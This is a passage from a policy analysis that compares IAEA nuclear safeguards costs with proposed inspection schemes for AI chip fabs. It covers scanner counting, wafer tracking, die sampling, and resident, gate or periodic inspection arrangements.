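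Dougherty and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory listed about 875 nuclear facilities in these countries and assigned each type a number of person-days of inspection, based on the IAEA's experience. They compared three inspection systems. Full safeguards would cover all peaceful nuclear activities, as in a country without nuclear weapons. A narrower system would apply similar checks only to enrichment and reprocessing plants and to sites that handle their products. Under the lightest system, countries would still declare nearly everything, but inspectors would make fewer checks and concentrate on what the plants produced and where it went.

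| Added each year | Full safeguards | Narrower system | Lighter checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-days | 35,000 | 29,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost | $280 million | $230 million | $80 million |
| New inspectors | 850 | 710 | 240 |
| Share of effort at reprocessing plants | 61% | 74% | 70% |

In 1993 the IAEA's roughly 200 inspectors did a total of 8,200 person-days of inspection. Full safeguards in the eight countries would have multiplied that work by more than five, and even the lightest system would have more than doubled it. Each inspector averaged only 41 days inside plants that year, so at that rate 1,000 person-days at Rokkasho would occupy about 24 inspectors.

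A few large plants account for most of the effort. A large reprocessing plant takes 935 person-days a year, compared with 79 for a centrifuge plant that enriches uranium and nine for an ordinary power reactor. The 258 operating reactors in the study would together need about 3,600 person-days, less than four large reprocessing plants would, so the narrower system, which leaves most reactors out, saves only about a sixth of the effort. The lightest system saves far more because it allows only 300 person-days for each large reprocessing plant.

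The study's summary says that 19 large reprocessing plants would take 60 to 75% of the effort, but its tables do not quite support this. The study does not name the 19 plants. Its tables show 21 operating plants at 935 person-days each (six in Russia, four in China, three each in Britain, France and India, and two in the United States) and a further Chinese plant of unknown status. Nineteen plants would take only about half the effort under full safeguards. The 60 to 75% is the share for all 52 reprocessing facilities on the list, including small and closed ones. Rokkasho is not on the list, because Japan was already under full safeguards. The list probably includes the British plant THORP and the large French plants UP2 and UP3, which appear in a similar list in the *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*.

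A few plants dominate the total, so the estimate depends heavily on which of them are running. A closed reprocessing plant that still holds nuclear material needs only 30 person-days a year, so each closure saves 905 person-days. Ten closures would save more than the IAEA's whole effort in 1993. By 2008 the United States had shut one of its large plants and converted another to special operations. The total also depends on how thorough the list of facilities is. In an earlier edition of the study, Fishbone and Sanborn (1994) counted about 650 facilities and estimated that full safeguards would take 29,000 person-days, a sixth less than the later figure.

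The cost in dollars is less certain than the number of person-days. The IAEA estimated that a rigorous inspection system would take 25,400 person-days and $140 million, half the cost Brookhaven estimated. Most of the gap comes from the price per person-day. Brookhaven divided the 1993 budget by the 1993 inspection effort and got about $8,000. The IAEA quoted $7,200, but its totals work out to only about $5,600, and Dougherty and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy. Anyone pricing a new inspection system should therefore estimate the person-days first and show the price per day separately.

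Occasional inspections of suspicious sites would be cheap compared with routine work at large plants. Three visits a year to each of the eight countries, each by ten people for 12 days, would take 2,880 person-days. This would cost about $23 million, or just under $1 million a visit, and add roughly a tenth to the effort under the narrower system.

### Sharing the work or changing who pays

The IAEA could reduce its costs by letting others do most of the inspecting. Euratom, the European nuclear authority, already had inspectors at civilian plants in Britain and France. Dougherty and colleagues estimated that the IAEA could halve its effort in those two countries by checking Euratom's work instead of repeating it. Britain and France accounted for about 30% of the IAEA's total effort, so the overall saving would be about 15%. The saving could reach 40% if the United States and Russia also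 inspected each other, as well as India and Pakistan. Argentina and Brazil already had a joint inspection agency that worked alongside the IAEA.

These arrangements move the cost to other inspectors without removing it, and they depend on trust. Other countries might suspect Euratom of covering up for two of its own members. Rivals such as India and Pakistan have a better reason to inspect each other strictly, but they may be less willing to let each other in. However, Dougherty and colleagues thought the United States and Russia might prefer each other's inspectors to an international team whose members could learn how to make weapons.

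Shea proposes changing the source of the money instead. He suggests, among other ideas, that companies exporting nuclear plants design the safeguards equipment with the IAEA and the future operator, then supply it as part of the sale. The IAEA would not have to buy the equipment, which would be in the plans from the beginning. But the agency would again be using instruments from an interested party, so it would have to pay to authenticate them, as it did at Rokkasho.

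His proposed surcharge avoids that difficulty. Nuclear utilities would pay a fixed percentage of their generating costs into a common fund. A rate of 1% would have raised $700 million a year in the United States alone, nearly six times what the IAEA spent on verification worldwide in 2005. Because the charge is a percentage, income would keep up with inflation without new negotiations. Since every operator would pay at the same rate, no host state could reduce the inspectors' budget by withdrawing its support for one plant.

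The IAEA would find such a charge hard to introduce, because it might have to revise its Statute. Shea thinks the charge would fit best into a new treaty. The founders of an inspection agency for chip fabs would have to write a treaty anyway, so they could include a charge on production from the start.

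## Working out what inspectors would have to verify in a megafab

What inspectors would have to verify in a fab depends on what governments agree to do about AI chips. If governments agreed only to freeze their chipmaking capacity, inspectors would mainly have to count the fab's scanners and confirm that the declared ones are present. To enforce a limit on production, they would also have to check how much the fab uses its scanners and how much it makes. To keep a register of AI chips, they would have to record which chips the fab makes and track where each one goes.

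Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production, but only three include fab inspections. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives a maximum number of chips and a list of authorised designs as examples of rules that fab inspectors could check.

### An example fab

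The calculations below use a hypothetical fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, classes its fabs as "mini" at about 10,000 wafers a month, "mega" at about 25,000 and "giga" at more than 100,000. The example is on the border of the giga class. TSMC's six giga sites can process over 13 million wafers a year, an average of about 180,000 a month each, but much of that capacity is for older types of chip that don't need EUV scanners.

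For the newest chips, 100,000 wafers a month is a lot for one site. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that TSMC's capacity for its 2-nanometre process should approach that figure by the end of 2026, but TSMC has split that capacity between two sites. An earlier 3-nanometre process reached a capacity of around 60,000 wafers a month at a single site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*.

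Each wafer carries many copies of a die, the rectangle of silicon that becomes a chip. A standard EUV scanner can print at most 26 by 33 millimetres in one exposure, and the largest AI dies come close to that limit. A common approximation gives the number of whole dies on a round wafer:

dies = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and A is the area of a die, 858 mm². The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area and comes to 82. The second subtracts about 23 for dies cut off by the wafer's edge. This leaves about 60 dies per wafer, or 6 million a month if every wafer carries AI dies.

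The example fab is meant to be a hard case for inspectors. It would print 72 million AI dies a year, more than any real fab makes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist worldwide. Many dies fail, and some chips contain more than one, but the example still overstates what a real site would send to AI data centres.

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
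| Wafers started | 100,000 a month | Public: lower limit of TSMC's largest size class |
| Large dies per wafer | 60 | Calculated from the largest printable area |
| Wafers carrying AI dies | All | Assumption |
| Share of dies that work (yield) | 60% | Assumption, because fabs keep it secret |
| Time a wafer spends in the fab | 3 months | Assumption |
| EUV scanners | 50 | Assumption |
| Passes through an EUV scanner per wafer | 25 | Assumption |
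| Passes each scanner can handle | 2,400 a day | Assumption |
| Code that inspectors can read on every wafer | Yes | Assumption |

Chipmakers commonly mark wafers with codes, but an agreement would have to guarantee that inspectors could read and trust those codes. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, treats unique identifiers on AI chips as something a treaty would require.

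### Counting the scanners

To confirm that the scanners are present, inspectors would count them and check their serial numbers against the fab's declaration. They could also check the numbers against ASML's delivery records. A scanner is about the size of a bus and has to be taken apart to be moved, and reinstalling it would probably take months. Inspectors could therefore visit periodically, as they do at a power reactor, and expect to find the scanners still in place.

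Inspection effort depends more on the number of sites than on the number of scanners. Suppose each visit takes four person-days for briefings, records and a walk through the building, plus a tenth of a person-day per scanner. If all 50 scanners are in one building, the visit takes 9 person-days, or 0.18 per scanner. If the same scanners are spread over ten buildings, the visits take 45 person-days, or 0.9 per scanner, and travel would widen the difference.

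Looking for undeclared scanners takes longer, and the size of the building matters for this task. Baker suggests searching fabs for hidden machines, checking the building against its plans to find secret rooms, and monitoring what the fab buys. Inspectors would do most of the checking against plans once, ideally during construction, as at Rokkasho.

A scanner count also gives a rough upper limit on production, as Wasil and colleagues point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). For the example fab the limit is:

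50 scanners × 2,400 passes × 30 days ÷ 25 passes per wafer = 144,000 wafers a month

The operator declares 100,000 wafers a month but could make another 44,000, with 2.6 million dies on them, without adding a scanner. Counting scanners may be enough to verify a freeze on capacity, but it is a poor way to enforce a limit on chip production.

### Measuring how much the scanners run

Inspectors could narrow this range by recording how much each scanner runs. Baker proposes putting instruments on the chipmaking machines or on their power supplies. More scanners need more instruments, though 50 scanners in one building can share a data system and a maintenance team. The instruments have to run continuously, because a scanner keeps no physical trace of past work that inspectors could check independently.

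To convert even a perfect count of passes into a number of wafers, inspectors have to estimate how often operators strip and repeat faulty exposures, how many test wafers they run, and how much they make of each design, since designs need different numbers of passes. The inspectors are therefore measuring production indirectly, much as inspectors at Rokkasho measure plutonium. If the estimate has a 1% error, the smallest loss they can reliably detect is 3.3% of production, by the same calculation as for plutonium. That is 3,300 wafers a month, or about 200,000 dies.

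Closing the accounts more often would not help much, because inspectors would have to do so every 13 minutes to detect the loss of one wafer.

Measuring scanner use can still reveal large-scale undeclared production. It can also confirm that a fab has shut down, since its scanners should then make no passes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that satellite images and electricity monitoring could verify a shutdown too.

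### Following the chips

Inspectors would follow the chips by counting wafers and finding out what is on them. The example fab ships about 4,000 full pods a month, or one every 11 minutes. The effort of reading every wafer's code by hand would rise in proportion to the number of wafers. With automatic readers, the effort would depend more on the number of exits and different designs, and on how often something failed to match.

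A fab can make chips to many different designs. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, and its 3-nanometre lines supply both smartphones and high-performance computing. If inspectors relied on the operator's labels, the operator could label AI dies as phone processors and the wafer count would still be correct.

A visitor to the production floor could not tell what kind of chip was being made, because the wafers are in closed pods and the circuits are too small to see. The size of the dies is visible on a finished wafer, which holds about 60 large AI dies or about 640 phone processors of 100 mm². But die size does not reliably identify AI chips, because server processors can be large too and an AI chip can consist of several smaller dies in one package.

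*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), one of the draft agreements, states that a chip's function is hard to discern from the outside. It also states that AI chips are easy to tell from others by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Both statements can be true, but at different stages of production. The memory comes from other factories and joins the die only during packaging, after the wafer has left the fab. The matrix circuits are already on the wafer, but an inspector needs the design files or a microscope to recognise them.

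Inspectors at the fab therefore need to check the design itself. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), they could infer various performance characteristics of a chip by studying its design or taking apart a finished chip. Wasil and colleagues suggest examining a sample of chips, perhaps midway through production, to see whether they contain the features an agreement requires.

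The sample can be small if the cheating is extensive. If 1% of the wafers labelled as phone chips actually carry AI dies, inspectors who check 300 randomly chosen wafers have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would need the same 300 at a fab ten times larger. But if only 100 wafers in 100,000 are mislabelled, they would need to check about 3,000 a month. A camera that measured the size of the dies could check most of the wafers, and inspectors could use the microscope only for doubtful cases.

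Photomasks may offer a better control point. A photomask is the plate that holds the pattern for one layer of a chip, so a fab cannot print a design without its masks. There are also far fewer masks than wafers. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, reports that fabs test a mask on several EUV scanners and may then use it on only one. Inspectors could examine the masks for a new design once, register them, and record which mask was in the scanner for each pass, which would give them evidence of what the fab printed on each wafer. This method is an inference from how fabs work and has not been tested, and chip designers would object to anyone examining their masks.

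Wafers usually go from the fab to another site, where workers cut them up and package the dies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory of who owns each AI chip. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring runs from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until the chip is in a declared data centre. The fab's inspectors would have to give the next team an accurate list of wafers so that team could check that 60 dies came out of each one.

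### Whether the fab is more like a reactor or a reprocessing plant

Three questions from the history of reprocessing plants help determine how to inspect a megafab: whether inspectors count or measure what is controlled, how fast it flows through the plant, and how soon they must detect a loss. For lithography scanners, all three answers favour periodic visits, partly because inspectors can count the machines and the machines hardly ever move.

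Wafers are countable too, but about 3,300 leave the example fab every day, and nobody has agreed a deadline for detecting a loss. Scher and colleagues would require states to update their registers of AI chips at least every 90 days, in which time the fab ships roughly 300,000 wafers. A sensible deadline would depend on how quickly a state could turn stolen wafers into a working computer. The state would also need high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make, and advanced packaging, which TSMC dominates. If it had already stockpiled the memory and built a secret packaging line, it might need only weeks. The IAEA's conversion times for nuclear material are based on similarly pessimistic assumptions.

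The fab also resembles Rokkasho in ways that matter for inspectors. It runs day and night, and an advanced wafer can go through more than a thousand steps. Software chooses a machine for each step based on which machines are free and which give the best results, so wafers don't follow a fixed path that inspectors could learn. Because the operator owns the software, inspectors would have to authenticate any data they took from it.

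Yet inspectors can ignore most of those steps. A wafer stays a single item they can count from beginning to end, unlike a fuel assembly, which is dissolved in a tank. If inspectors record every wafer that enters and leaves the production area, they need to know what happened in between only when the counts don't match or when they doubt what the fab printed on the wafers.

Yield looks at first like the fab's version of material unaccounted for (MUF). If inspectors estimated the number of working dies by multiplying the number of wafers by 60 dies per wafer and by the declared yield, an operator that declared 59% when the true yield was 60% could hide 60,000 working dies every month. Inspectors could not easily detect this, because yield changes as engineers improve a process and companies guard the figures closely. TSMC's annual report, for example, describes the progress of its 2-nanometre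 yield only as "excellent".

But a failed die is still an object. Missing plutonium may be no more than a measurement error, while a failed die is on the wafer, and after cutting it is in a bin. Inspectors don't need to know the yield if they account for every die:

dies on the wafer = dies passed + dies rejected

Scher and colleagues include a rule that broken or defective AI chips count as functional until inspectors have certified their destruction. An operator would gain nothing by calling a good die bad, provided inspectors controlled the rejects. In the example, the rejects amount to 2.4 million dies a month, but they weigh less than four tonnes and could be stored in a locked room until they were crushed.

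Counting the rejects would reveal the yield to the inspectors. To avoid this, a device at the packaging site could report only that all 60 dies from a wafer are accounted for, not how many passed. Alternatively, the detailed records could be kept on site under the seals of both sides, as the IAEA and Japan did with JNFL's sensitive drawings. Companies would probably prefer the device, but inspectors would still need a way to test it.

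### Looking for 100 missing wafers

Suppose the example fab has 300,000 wafers in process at the beginning of a month. It starts 100,000 more, ships 97,000 and scraps 2,900. It should now have 300,100, but inspectors find 300,000. The gap is 100 wafers, or 0.1% of the month's starts, and those wafers carry 6,000 dies. The calculation has the same form as the one for plutonium.

Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, contains one large die. If each missing die were as powerful as an H100, the 100 wafers would hold 375 times the limit. At a yield of 60%, 3,600 dies would work, which is still 225 times the limit.

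The limit is based on how long an illegal training run would take. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to complete the smallest training run their agreement prohibits. At the same efficiency, 3,600 H100s would need a little over three days.

One missing wafer, with 36 working dies, would exceed the 16-chip limit. That limit applies to computers that people may keep outside the monitoring system, not to losses at the factory. The draft requires inspectors to track every new AI chip made there. A negotiator could choose a more generous figure for production, but it is useful to see whether inspectors could meet this one.

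Measured as a share of throughput, detecting one missing wafer is much harder than the task at Rokkasho, where 8 kg is 0.1% of a year's plutonium. One wafer is less than 0.0001% of the example fab's yearly production. If inspectors had to measure silicon by weight, they could not detect the loss.

Inspectors can reduce a gap of 100 wafers to zero because each wafer has its own code. They compare the list of wafers that should be in the fab with the list of those they found to identify the missing ones. They then look up where a code reader last recorded each one and ask the operator to explain. Perhaps a reader misread some codes, a wafer broke and nobody entered it as scrap, or engineers took several away for analysis. Inspectors can check each explanation by examining the wafer, its fragments or another record.

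Inspectors at Rokkasho cannot do this, because no record can identify which 8 kg is missing, and remeasuring everything only produces another uncertain figure.

Random checks alone would not find the 100 wafers reliably. The fab holds about 12,000 pods. If the operator took one wafer from each of 100 pods, inspectors would need to open about 350 pods for a 95% chance of finding a gap. If the operator emptied four pods and filled them with blank wafers, inspectors would need to open more than half of all the pods for the same chance. Because an operator who knew this would empty whole pods, automatic readers that check every wafer are more practical than occasional sampling, although inspectors would still need samples to test the readers.

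Inspectors also have to count every wafer that comes in. If an operator brings in undeclared blank wafers, prints AI dies on them and takes them out by an unmonitored route, the declared accounts will still balance. Baker suggests watching a fab's purchases of materials for this reason. The scanner instruments would help only if the hidden production exceeded about 3,300 wafers a month. Below that level, inspectors depend on controlling the entrances and exits. They would also have to guard against an operator putting the same code on two wafers so that it could show them one and smuggle out the other.

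Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking production would still work if dangerous AI came to need fewer chips, because inspectors follow each chip individually. The example supports this as far as the accounts go, since inspectors who can identify 100 missing wafers from a list can also identify one. But theft becomes more attractive when a single wafer is enough, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it would become easier to acquire chips illicitly, for example in transit. A wafer is less than a millimetre thick and weighs about 130 grams, so someone could carry one out in a briefcase. Inspectors therefore could not rely on watching only the trucks.

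## Choosing between resident inspectors, gate monitoring and periodic visits

If one person can carry a wafer out in a briefcase, inspectors or instruments have to watch the exits whenever the fab is running. This could be done by a resident team like Rokkasho's, permanent inspectors at the gates, or instruments that inspectors visit periodically. Published proposals for AI agreements mention all of these options, usually in a line or two. None gives the number or cost of the inspectors a fab would need.

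### What the proposals ask for at fabs

Baker describes the fullest scheme in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The scheme combines instruments on the chipmaking machines with searches for hidden machines, checks of the building's design and permanent monitoring at the gates. Baker offers it as evidence that methods from nuclear arms control could work for chips, and says explicitly that it is not a policy suggestion.

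The same work includes rough cost comparisons, mostly for data centres. One compares the likely number of inspections with the IAEA's total of about 2,900 field inspections a year. That number is a poor guide to staffing at a fab, because a permanent post at a gate might count as a single inspection and still take 1,095 person-days a year. Baker also assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production, and warns that costs "could be much higher" if they can't.

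Scher and Thiergart call for both physical inspections and continuous monitoring of fabs. They consider tracking new chips comparatively easy because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly counts fewer than two dozen plants making chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, and describes a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likewise proposes unique identifiers, a chain of custody and random audits. But a registry works only if somebody checks that the fab records every chip it makes.

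Other proposals are less demanding. Wasil and colleagues want inspectors to determine how many chips a fab makes and what kind, and they mention continuous monitoring as an option. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists surveillance and on-site inspections but doesn't specify how often inspectors would come.

The strictest text is Scher and colleagues' draft agreement of November 2025. It would require monitoring of every stage of production, including the production of high-bandwidth memory, but it leaves the methods to an unwritten annex. If monitoring at a plant is not feasible, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until the agreement's technical body accepts its monitoring arrangements. Koopmanschap and Barten include the same rule in their July 2026 survey of possible controls.

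This rule would give operators a strong reason to cooperate, but it could be very expensive at the start. The draft gives states 120 days to declare and consolidate their existing clusters of AI chips but has no comparable period for equipping fabs. If the example fab had to stop for 120 days while technicians installed instruments, it would lose 400,000 wafers of output.

Inspectors would also need a legal right to enter, which is complicated in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent in Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

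### A resident team with its own instruments

An inspection team modelled on Rokkasho's would keep at least one inspector in the fab on every shift. Counters would record each pass through the 50 scanners, and readers would log the code of every wafer entering or leaving the production area. A laboratory would check a sample of the wafers to see what was on them.

Resident inspectors would spend much of their time on small discrepancies. Suppose the operator reports shipping 3,300 wafers in a day and the readers record 3,298. A resident can find out within hours whether a reader missed two codes or two wafers never reached the exit. If a reader breaks down, the inspector can hold the next few pods and read the codes by hand. The fab ships fewer than six pods an hour, so one person could keep up for a while.

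With this system, inspectors could count the scanners, measure their use and follow the chips. They could still miss AI dies on wafers that the operator had labelled as phone processors if the laboratory's sample was too small. They would also lose track of the wafers at the packaging site unless a second team took over there.

The operator would have to provide offices, a laboratory, space for cables and access at any hour. In return, the inspectors would find most faults quickly, because they could compare several records. To hide production, the operator would have to make the scanner counts, the wafer counts and the stock on the floor agree. This check would fail if all three records came from the operator's own software, so at least the wafer readers should belong to the inspectors.

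Governments already station inspectors in commercial plants. Scher and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator has two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses may not operate without a government inspector on site. The nuclear inspectors get to know a plant well and can turn up at any time, but two people cannot cover every shift. An agency that wanted somebody at a fab's exits day and night would need a much larger team.

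### Permanent inspectors at the gate

The precedent for gate monitoring comes from missile factories. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned most US and Soviet missiles with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons. To check that each side's factories had stopped shipping them, the treaty allowed thirteen years of inspections at designated plants, with permanent monitoring at the gates. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it, but they could not enter the vehicles or the plant.

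According to Baker, the two countries used gate monitoring at three missile plants. They sent 30 monitors to live and work nearby. A fence with sensors, or cameras with motion detectors and lights, ensured that large objects left only through a few gates, and the plant had to announce them in advance. The rules banned open underground passages and required notice of incoming helicopters and cranes except in emergencies. The monitors had their own power supply.

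Baker does not say whether there were 30 monitors at each plant or 30 across all three. If each worked 220 days a year, 30 people could fill about six continuous posts, which would mean six per plant in the first case and two in the second. Even two posts per plant is twice the one in the estimate for Rokkasho, although the monitors never went inside the plants.

Gate monitoring suited missiles because monitors could ignore any vehicle too small to hold one. At a fab, it would work for the scanners. Once inspectors had counted them, the gate staff could confirm that no scanner had arrived or left in a large crate. It would not work for wafers, which are small enough to carry out in a bag.

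Inspectors would therefore have to check people too. If 3,000 people left the site each day and each bag search took 30 seconds, the searches alone would take 25 hours, or a little over three person-days. That is about one post staffed around the clock, but most of the searches would come at shift changes, when a single inspector could not keep up.

Monitoring a boundary around the production area would be easier than monitoring one around the whole site. Workers already have to change out of their cleanroom suits when they leave it, and few need to carry anything out. Pods could leave through one or two hatches fitted with code readers. Inspectors should also insist that the operator keep wafer saws out of the production area, because the 60 large dies cut from one wafer weigh less than 100 grams and fit in a pocket.

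Gate inspectors cannot measure how much the scanners run, and they can check what is on the wafers only by taking samples at the exit. They also cannot tell whether the operator is building up a stock of finished wafers inside. If it finished 1,000 extra wafers a month and kept them, inspectors counting the blank wafers coming in would know that 1,000 more were staying inside each month, but not whether they were finished. After a year, the stock would fill 480 pods and contain 720,000 large dies, which a state that withdrew from the agreement could collect in a day.

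This arrangement imposes little on the operator beyond searches and some control over traffic, because the inspectors never see the production process. Its main disadvantage is that inspectors may not learn of a failure. A state that smuggles out a missile eventually has to test and deploy it, which other countries may notice, though detection can still be slow. When Russia later developed a missile that violated the treaty, the United States accused it about five years after development began, according to Baker. The example fab would ship six million wafers in that time. If inspectors missed some of them at the gate, they might find out only when an unregistered chip turned up in a data centre.

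### Instruments with periodic and short-notice visits

The IAEA increasingly uses instruments that work with no inspector present. Scher and colleagues quote its figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals at nuclear plants worldwide. A fab could have counters on its scanners, code readers and cameras at its exits, and seals on doors that nobody normally uses. The instruments would send encrypted data to the agency, and inspectors would visit perhaps once a month, on dates the operator could not predict.

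This would be as good as a resident team for counting scanners, because the scanners would still be there at the next visit. The counters would measure scanner use equally well. Tracking wafers would depend on the readers. If every reader at an exit failed and a technician took two days to arrive, about 6,700 wafers could leave unrecorded.

Inspectors could prevent this with a door that stays locked until two separate readers have recorded the pod. If the readers broke down, about 133 pods a day would pile up, so the operator would have a good reason to maintain the readers and nothing to gain by sabotaging them. But the locked door would not stop an employee from carrying a wafer out through another door in a bag.

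Visiting inspectors also need some of the fab's recent output to be on site when they arrive. Baker suggests that data centres and storage sites could be required to hold AI chips for a minimum time before shipping them, so that inspectors could find the chips they asked to see. If a fab declared each day's output of finished wafers and held it for three days, a visiting inspector would find about 10,000 wafers to compare with the declarations. Twelve visits a year would cover 36 days' output, or about 10% of the year's total. An operator who falsified one day's declaration would have a 10% chance of being caught, and one who did so on 30 days spread over the year would have a 96% chance, provided the inspectors recognised the falsification when they saw it.

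How much notice the operator gets also matters. Baker reports that states with the IAEA's stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, must admit inspectors within two hours, down from 24 hours previously. For scanners, 24 hours is short enough, because nobody can dismantle and remove one overnight. Someone could hide 100 wafers in minutes, so even two hours is too long unless cameras or readers cover the exits in the meantime.

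The people being inspected can also stage a visit. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), one of the defendants impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. The paper recommends that companies name their representatives in advance and that inspectors check their credentials on arrival. Faking 50 working scanners would be hard, but presenting a few relabelled wafer pods would be much easier. Inspectors should therefore use their own records to choose which wafers to check.

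The operator would have to accept visits at short notice and hold about 10,000 finished wafers in stock at any time. Most failures would appear as a gap in the data or a locked door. A well-faked signal would be more dangerous, because it would look like normal operation until an inspector tested the instrument.

### What a fab laboratory would do

Chemists at Rokkasho measure how much plutonium a sample contains, whereas inspectors in a fab laboratory would check whether a chip's circuits matched the declared design. They would choose wafers at random by their codes and take one die from each. Technicians would grind or etch away the die's layers, photographing each one with an electron microscope, and compare the images with the design files. They would look for the large blocks of matrix-multiplying circuits found in AI chips, and for any control mechanism the agreement required.

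Besides independent teardowns of this kind, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes working with the companies that supply chip-design software. Scher and Thiergart say the parties may have to evaluate each other's chip designs as well as test the finished chips. Microscopy cannot replace that evaluation, because a chip that perfectly matched the approved design would still contain any back door a state had hidden in the design.

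Inspectors need to sample 300 wafers a month to detect 1% mislabelling. If they destroyed these wafers, the operator would lose 0.3% of its output. They could avoid nearly all of this loss by examining failed dies instead, which normally carry the same pattern as the good ones. At a yield of 60%, a wafer of large AI dies has about 24 rejects. Inspectors would collect the failed dies at the packaging site, after workers had cut up the wafers, and would need a record linking each die to its wafer. They would also have to vary which part of the wafer they sampled, in case the operator had printed two designs on it.

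A regional laboratory would probably be enough for this work. Rokkasho needed one on site because its samples are radioactive and inspectors need the results before the next balance, about ten days later. A silicon die weighs less than two grams and stays the same for years. A late result would still be useful if the agreement had a reliable register, because inspectors could trace and examine other chips from the same batch. But if the analysis took 30 days, the example fab would ship another 100,000 wafers, so inspectors should examine every new design before full production begins.

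One laboratory could serve several fabs. Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three plants run the TSMC process used for most AI chips. If the agency had a second laboratory elsewhere, both could examine some of the same samples, and one could take over if the other closed. Rokkasho's inspectors have only the operator's laboratory as a back-up.

The argument for a regional laboratory is weaker if inspectors take wafers midway through production, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. Customers can buy a finished chip and take it apart, so the operator reveals little by handing one over. An unfinished wafer shows how the fab makes its chips, and it may be worthless after leaving the cleanroom. For these samples, inspectors would need a small room with a microscope at the fab, and both sides would seal the room.

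### Fitting inspection into old and new fabs

Any monitoring equipment in today's advanced fabs would have to be retrofitted. At Rokkasho, late changes were expensive partly because radiation would soon make the equipment inaccessible. Technicians can still reach the scanners in a working fab, so the main cost would be lost production. If installing a counter stopped each of the example fab's 50 scanners for eight hours, the fab would lose 40,000 passes, equivalent to 1,600 wafers or 1.6% of a month's output. The operator could reduce the loss by scheduling the work during routine maintenance.

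Inspectors could own some instruments and take copied signals from others, as they did with Rokkasho's tank gauges. They could own the readers at the exits and take copied signals from the scanners, because the readers' wafer counts matter more and would help expose false scanner data. They would still have to authenticate the copied signals, and should agree on how to do so before the cables are installed.

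A new fab could be designed to be much easier to inspect. The architects could limit the production area to a few exits, each with space for two readers, and include a store for finished wafers and separate ducts for the inspectors' cables. ASML could build the same tamper-resistant counter into every EUV scanner before delivery. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already publishes design guidelines that make nuclear plants easier to inspect and reduce the cost of compliance. An AI agreement would need similar guidelines before the operator approved the drawings. Otherwise its inspectors would see the design early but not know what to ask for, as happened to the IAEA at Rokkasho.

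Operators would worry about trade secrets and contamination under any of these arrangements. Baker describes how hosts in nuclear arms control escort inspectors, control where they go and supply some of their equipment, which the inspectors may test. At a fab, the host could cover screens and keep inspectors away from machines they did not need to see. Instruments could report a count or a match without revealing the process settings. Inspectors should not copy the IAEA's yearly stocktaking, which at a large nuclear plant can occupy ten inspectors for one to two weeks and usually requires a shutdown. The example fab would lose about 47,000 wafers in a two-week shutdown, far more than it would lose from installing the counters. If every wafer had a code, inspectors could check the stock while the fab kept running.

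### Matching the inspectors to the agreement

The table compares what each arrangement could do at the example fab.

| Task | Resident team | Gate monitoring | Instruments and visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count scanners | Yes | Only arrivals and departures after a first count | Yes |
| Measure scanner use | Yes, with some error | No | Yes, with some error |
| Follow wafers out of the fab | Yes | Yes, if inspectors check people as well as pods | Yes, while the readers work, but not wafers in bags |
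| Confirm the chip design | By sampling | By sampling at the exit | By sampling |
| Notice finished wafers piling up inside | Yes | No | At the next visit |
| Time before an inspector can investigate | Hours | Hours at the gate, but no access inside | Hours to days |

If governments agreed only to freeze the number of scanners, a resident team would waste inspectors' time. Periodic visits would be enough, perhaps with a camera at each of the few doors large enough for a scanner.

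To verify a limit on production, inspectors would need instruments that ran all the time. They should not rely on the scanner counters alone, because with a 1% error in converting passes into wafers, the counters would reliably reveal hidden production only above 3.3% of output, or about 3,300 wafers a month. Readers at the exits would give a much better count, and inspectors could test the readers during short-notice visits. If the limit allowed for the loss of a few hundred wafers, inspectors would not need to stay at the fab overnight.

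A register of every AI chip is much more demanding, because one missing wafer could hold more working chips than the draft agreement allows outside monitored sites. For this kind of agreement, the best choice is probably to combine installed instruments with at least one continuously staffed post at the edge of the production area. The inspectors on duty would check people leaving, deal with reader faults and make unannounced visits inside. They would not need to watch the scanners or follow a wafer through the thousand or more steps of its production, and the laboratory could be elsewhere.

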